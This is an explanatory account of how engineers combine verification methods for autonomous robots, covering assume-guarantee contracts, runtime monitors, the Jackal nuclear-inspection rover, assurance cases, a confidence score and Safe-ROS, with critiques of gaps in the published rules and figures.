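Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues had already outlined a method for linking such results in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (2019). They proposed giving each node an assume-guarantee contract, which states what must be true of the node's inputs and what will then be true of its outputs. Engineers could check each node against its contract with any suitable technique, then reason about the whole system using only the contracts.

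One of their examples is an agent that chooses between routes. Its contract assumes that every route it receives contains the goal, and guarantees that it chooses the shortest. As printed, the guarantee requires the chosen route to be strictly shorter than every other, which is impossible if two routes tie for shortest. A contract can be wrong, so somebody has to check it against the system's purpose.

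In a workshop paper of December 2020, Cardoso and colleagues wrote out a rule for two nodes in sequence, where the output of node 1 is the input of node 2. If A stands for a node's assumption and G for its guarantee, the rule is:

```
A1 ⇒ ◇G1
G1 ⇒ A2
A2 ⇒ ◇G2
therefore  A1 ⇒ ◇G2
```

If A1 leads eventually to G1, G1 implies A2, and A2 leads eventually to G2, then A1 leads eventually to G2.

The step depends on timing. Suppose A1 is true at noon and node 1 delivers G1 at 12:05. A2 is then true at 12:05, so node 2's contract has to apply at 12:05. Holding at noon isn't enough, because A2 might be false then, and "if A2, then eventually G2" would be true even if node 2 never did anything. The contract must hold whenever input arrives, which is written in temporal logic as `□(A2 ⇒ ◇G2)`. The printed rule omits the `□`. In the full paper, the authors explain that a contract applies to each item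 a node takes from its input, which supplies the missing condition.

This method could have exposed the gap in the rover's radiation rule. Suppose the agent's contract assumed that high radiation always produces the status "Radiation". The printed Dafny condition guarantees only that low readings produce "Fine". That doesn't imply the agent's assumption, so `G1 ⇒ A2` would fail.

The full paper, *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, followed in 2022. The journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* published a revised version online in August 2026. It extends the workshop paper's sequence rule to any number of nodes, generalises that paper's rule for branching outputs, and gives rules for joining inputs and for loops.

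The joining rule assumes that each node's output stays available, so that all the inputs are there together. Users have to make sure of this, and that old outputs are still relevant. A "green" radiation status from waypoint 3 could still be available when the rover arrives at waypoint 4, but it would be the wrong status to act on. The loop rule assumes that every node finishes and produces a correct result for each input.

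### From contracts to monitors

Engineers write the contracts in the ROS Contract Language (RCL). Each contract lists a node's inputs, outputs, assumptions and guarantees, and names the ROS topics that carry the data. A tool called VANDA reads the contract and generates the specification and configuration file that ROSMonitoring needs.

VANDA translates only the guarantees in RCL contracts. The authors reason that one node's assumptions usually follow from another node's guarantees, so monitoring both would duplicate work. This reasoning doesn't hold for assumptions about the outside world. For example, the 2020 monitor checked that wind speed was never negative, but VANDA would not generate a monitor for this if a contract listed it as an assumption. The authors suggest adding monitors for assumptions in future.

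### The Jackal rover

The authors tested the method on a simulated Jackal rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. They reduced its software to four nodes and checked each one differently.

| Node | Main guarantee | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Reports exactly one position | Code review |
| Navigation | Recognises when the rover has reached its goal | 47 runs in simulation |
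| Agent | Inspects waypoints in turn, and returns to the entrance if radiation is orange or red | Model checking with AJPF |
| Radiation sensor | Labels readings green below 120, orange from 120 and red from 250 | Proof by hand |

Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed the localisation code because the simulated sensors had no noise, so they would have learned little from testing it in simulation. For the radiation sensor, they proved properties of a short program that models the node.

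They then applied the joining rule to the agent and the two nodes that feed it, navigation and the radiation sensor. They concluded that if the rover has a valid position and the radiation reading is not negative, the agent's guarantee will eventually hold. The link was easy to prove because the agent assumes only that the radiation status is red, orange or green, which are its only possible values. The proof would still have worked if the sensor's contract had labelled every reading green. The rules can detect a bad connection only if the assumptions exclude it.

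Luckcuck and colleagues timed the rover's patrol with and without monitors, averaging over 30 runs, and describe the overhead as negligible. These monitors only logged messages and did not intercept them. The authors also had to make the agent publish some of its beliefs on a ROS topic so that monitors could observe them.

The reported navigation figures can't all be right. The authors give an average miss of 21.4 cm, a worst of 43 cm, a best of 8 cm and a standard deviation of 4 mm. The worst run is 21.6 cm from the mean and the best is 13.4 cm from it. Even if the other 45 runs were as close to the mean as possible, the standard deviation would be about 3.7 cm, roughly nine times the printed figure. The authors may have meant 4 cm.

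The error matters because they infer from the small deviation that the rover nearly always stops about 21 cm from its goal, which is within their tolerance. The published figures don't show how many runs besides the worst one exceeded that tolerance.

### Between the contract and the check

The authors applied their rules by hand and omitted the proofs that the rules are sound, calling them "transparently sound". They hope to automate the reasoning with a theorem prover. A bigger limitation is that nothing formally links a node's contract to the check on that node. A person reads the contract and rewrites it for AJPF, Dafny or a test, and can lose part of its meaning.

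The contract says that if the rover is at waypoint *i* and has not inspected it, the agent's command must be to inspect *i*. In the GWENDOLEN program, however, the `inspect` action doesn't name a waypoint, so the AJPF property about inspecting waypoint 4 required only that some inspection eventually happen. The rover could therefore satisfy the property without inspecting waypoint 4.

The authors' second version uses the belief that the agent records after each inspection. That belief names the waypoint in the program but not in the repaired formula as printed, so the formula, read literally, has the same weakness. The omission is probably a misprint, since the authors' table for translating contracts into AJPF properties includes the waypoint number.

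There is a similar mismatch in the replacement agent that Luckcuck and colleagues wrote in Dafny to show that one implementation could be swapped for another. The contract requires the rover to go from waypoint *i* to waypoint *i* + 1, or to the exit if there is no next waypoint. The printed Dafny postcondition requires only that the list of commands include a move to some waypoint, so an agent that always chose waypoint 3 could satisfy it.

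The contracts can also differ from the mission's requirements. One requirement is that the rover inspect each waypoint unless the radiation there is "red", but under the agent's contract the rover returns to the entrance at "orange" as well. An orange reading at waypoint 7 would leave waypoints 8 to 12 uninspected even if none of them were red, which may be sensible caution but doesn't meet the requirement.

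Luckcuck and colleagues also re-examined 56 papers from their earlier survey to see how widely the method would apply. They judged the method suitable for the systems in 20 of them. Another 20 involved swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar parts, which the rules cannot yet handle.

### Joining evidence with an argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. In 2021, Bourbouh and colleagues used one to link results about a rover that explores a grid, visits unusually hot places and recharges when necessary. They identified 25 hazards and wrote 28 requirements, then checked a design of the rover with several tools.

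Luckcuck and colleagues used the model checker Kind2 to prove that the navigation system would not let the battery run out, which took less than 20 seconds. Kind2 also proved that the rover would visit every reachable hot place on grids up to 4 by 4, but on larger grids it had not finished after several days. They could not prove that the rover would never hit an obstacle, because they had no suitable model of its vision system. However, they used a method called Event-B to prove that the planner never produces a route containing a known obstacle.

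The assurance case links these results. For the battery, it includes claims that the logical formula matches the English requirement, that the tool is trustworthy and that the different models describe the same design. The team supported some of these claims by manual review. In the Curiosity study, the corresponding claim would be that the Dafny model makes the same decisions as the GWENDOLEN program. An assurance case would show that somebody had to check this claim, though it would not prove it.

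The contract rules allow logical deductions, but only about what the contracts describe. When the Jackal team applied their rules to this rover, they could derive that it recharges fully when required, but not that it never runs out of battery. An assurance case can also include a physical test or a judgement about a tool, but its conclusion depends on people accepting the argument.

Bourbouh and colleagues say that they did much of the integration ad hoc and that it required close cooperation between assurance experts and formal methods experts. Their safety case was interim because they had not built the full system.

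### A confidence score of 75%

In the 2019 contract paper, Farrell and colleagues also tried to measure confidence in a system that engineers had checked in several ways. They drew up a table with four nodes and three kinds of verification: testing, testing in simulation, and formal methods. They ticked the kinds that engineers might use on each node. Nine of the 12 boxes had ticks, so they gave the system a confidence score of 75%. Cardoso and colleagues repeat the score in their later book chapter.

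The score means very little. A tick records only that a technique is available for a node, not that anyone has used it or that the node passed. A brief test counts as much as a proof covering every case, and every node counts equally, however dangerous its failure would be. The vision node has only one tick, so leaving it out would raise the score to 8 out of 9, or 89%, without making the rover safer.

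The score is also based on the assumption that each extra technique adds something. In the Curiosity study, the printed Dafny condition and the monitor would earn more ticks together than either would alone, but both have the same gap about high radiation. The authors presented the score as a first attempt, and in the 2026 paper they still list measuring confidence as future work.

### Recent combinations

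Researchers are still combining these techniques. In the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. In one of their case studies, researchers used Dafny and ROSMonitoring to check a robotic arm designed to grasp space debris. The monitors detected faults the researchers had planted. Tests on physical hardware also revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

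*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies several techniques to one rule, that a robot must stop when an obstacle is within 5 cm. A standard ROS planner drives the robot, while a separate GWENDOLEN agent monitors the laser readings. If the agent requests a stop, a node between the planner and the wheels replaces every drive command with a speed of zero.

The authors used AJPF to check that if the agent believes it is too close to something, it eventually believes it has stopped. They used Dafny to prove that, in a model of the node in between, a stop request always produces a speed of zero. These results fit together more closely than those of 2020, because the agent outputs the stop request that the Dafny proof starts from. The authors also tested the robot in a laboratory by moving obstacles into its path, and it stopped every time.

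People still have to link the results. The rule uses the word "immediately", but AJPF could only check "eventually". The node in between is a Python program, and the authors wrote its Dafny model by hand.

The AJPF check may also be weaker than it appears. The simulated environment printed in the paper randomly gives the agent the input that it has stopped, but never the input that it is too close to an obstacle. If the full code is the same, the property was true because the situation it describes never arose. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee about the whole system, and that stopping may not be safe if the robot is somewhere hazardous.
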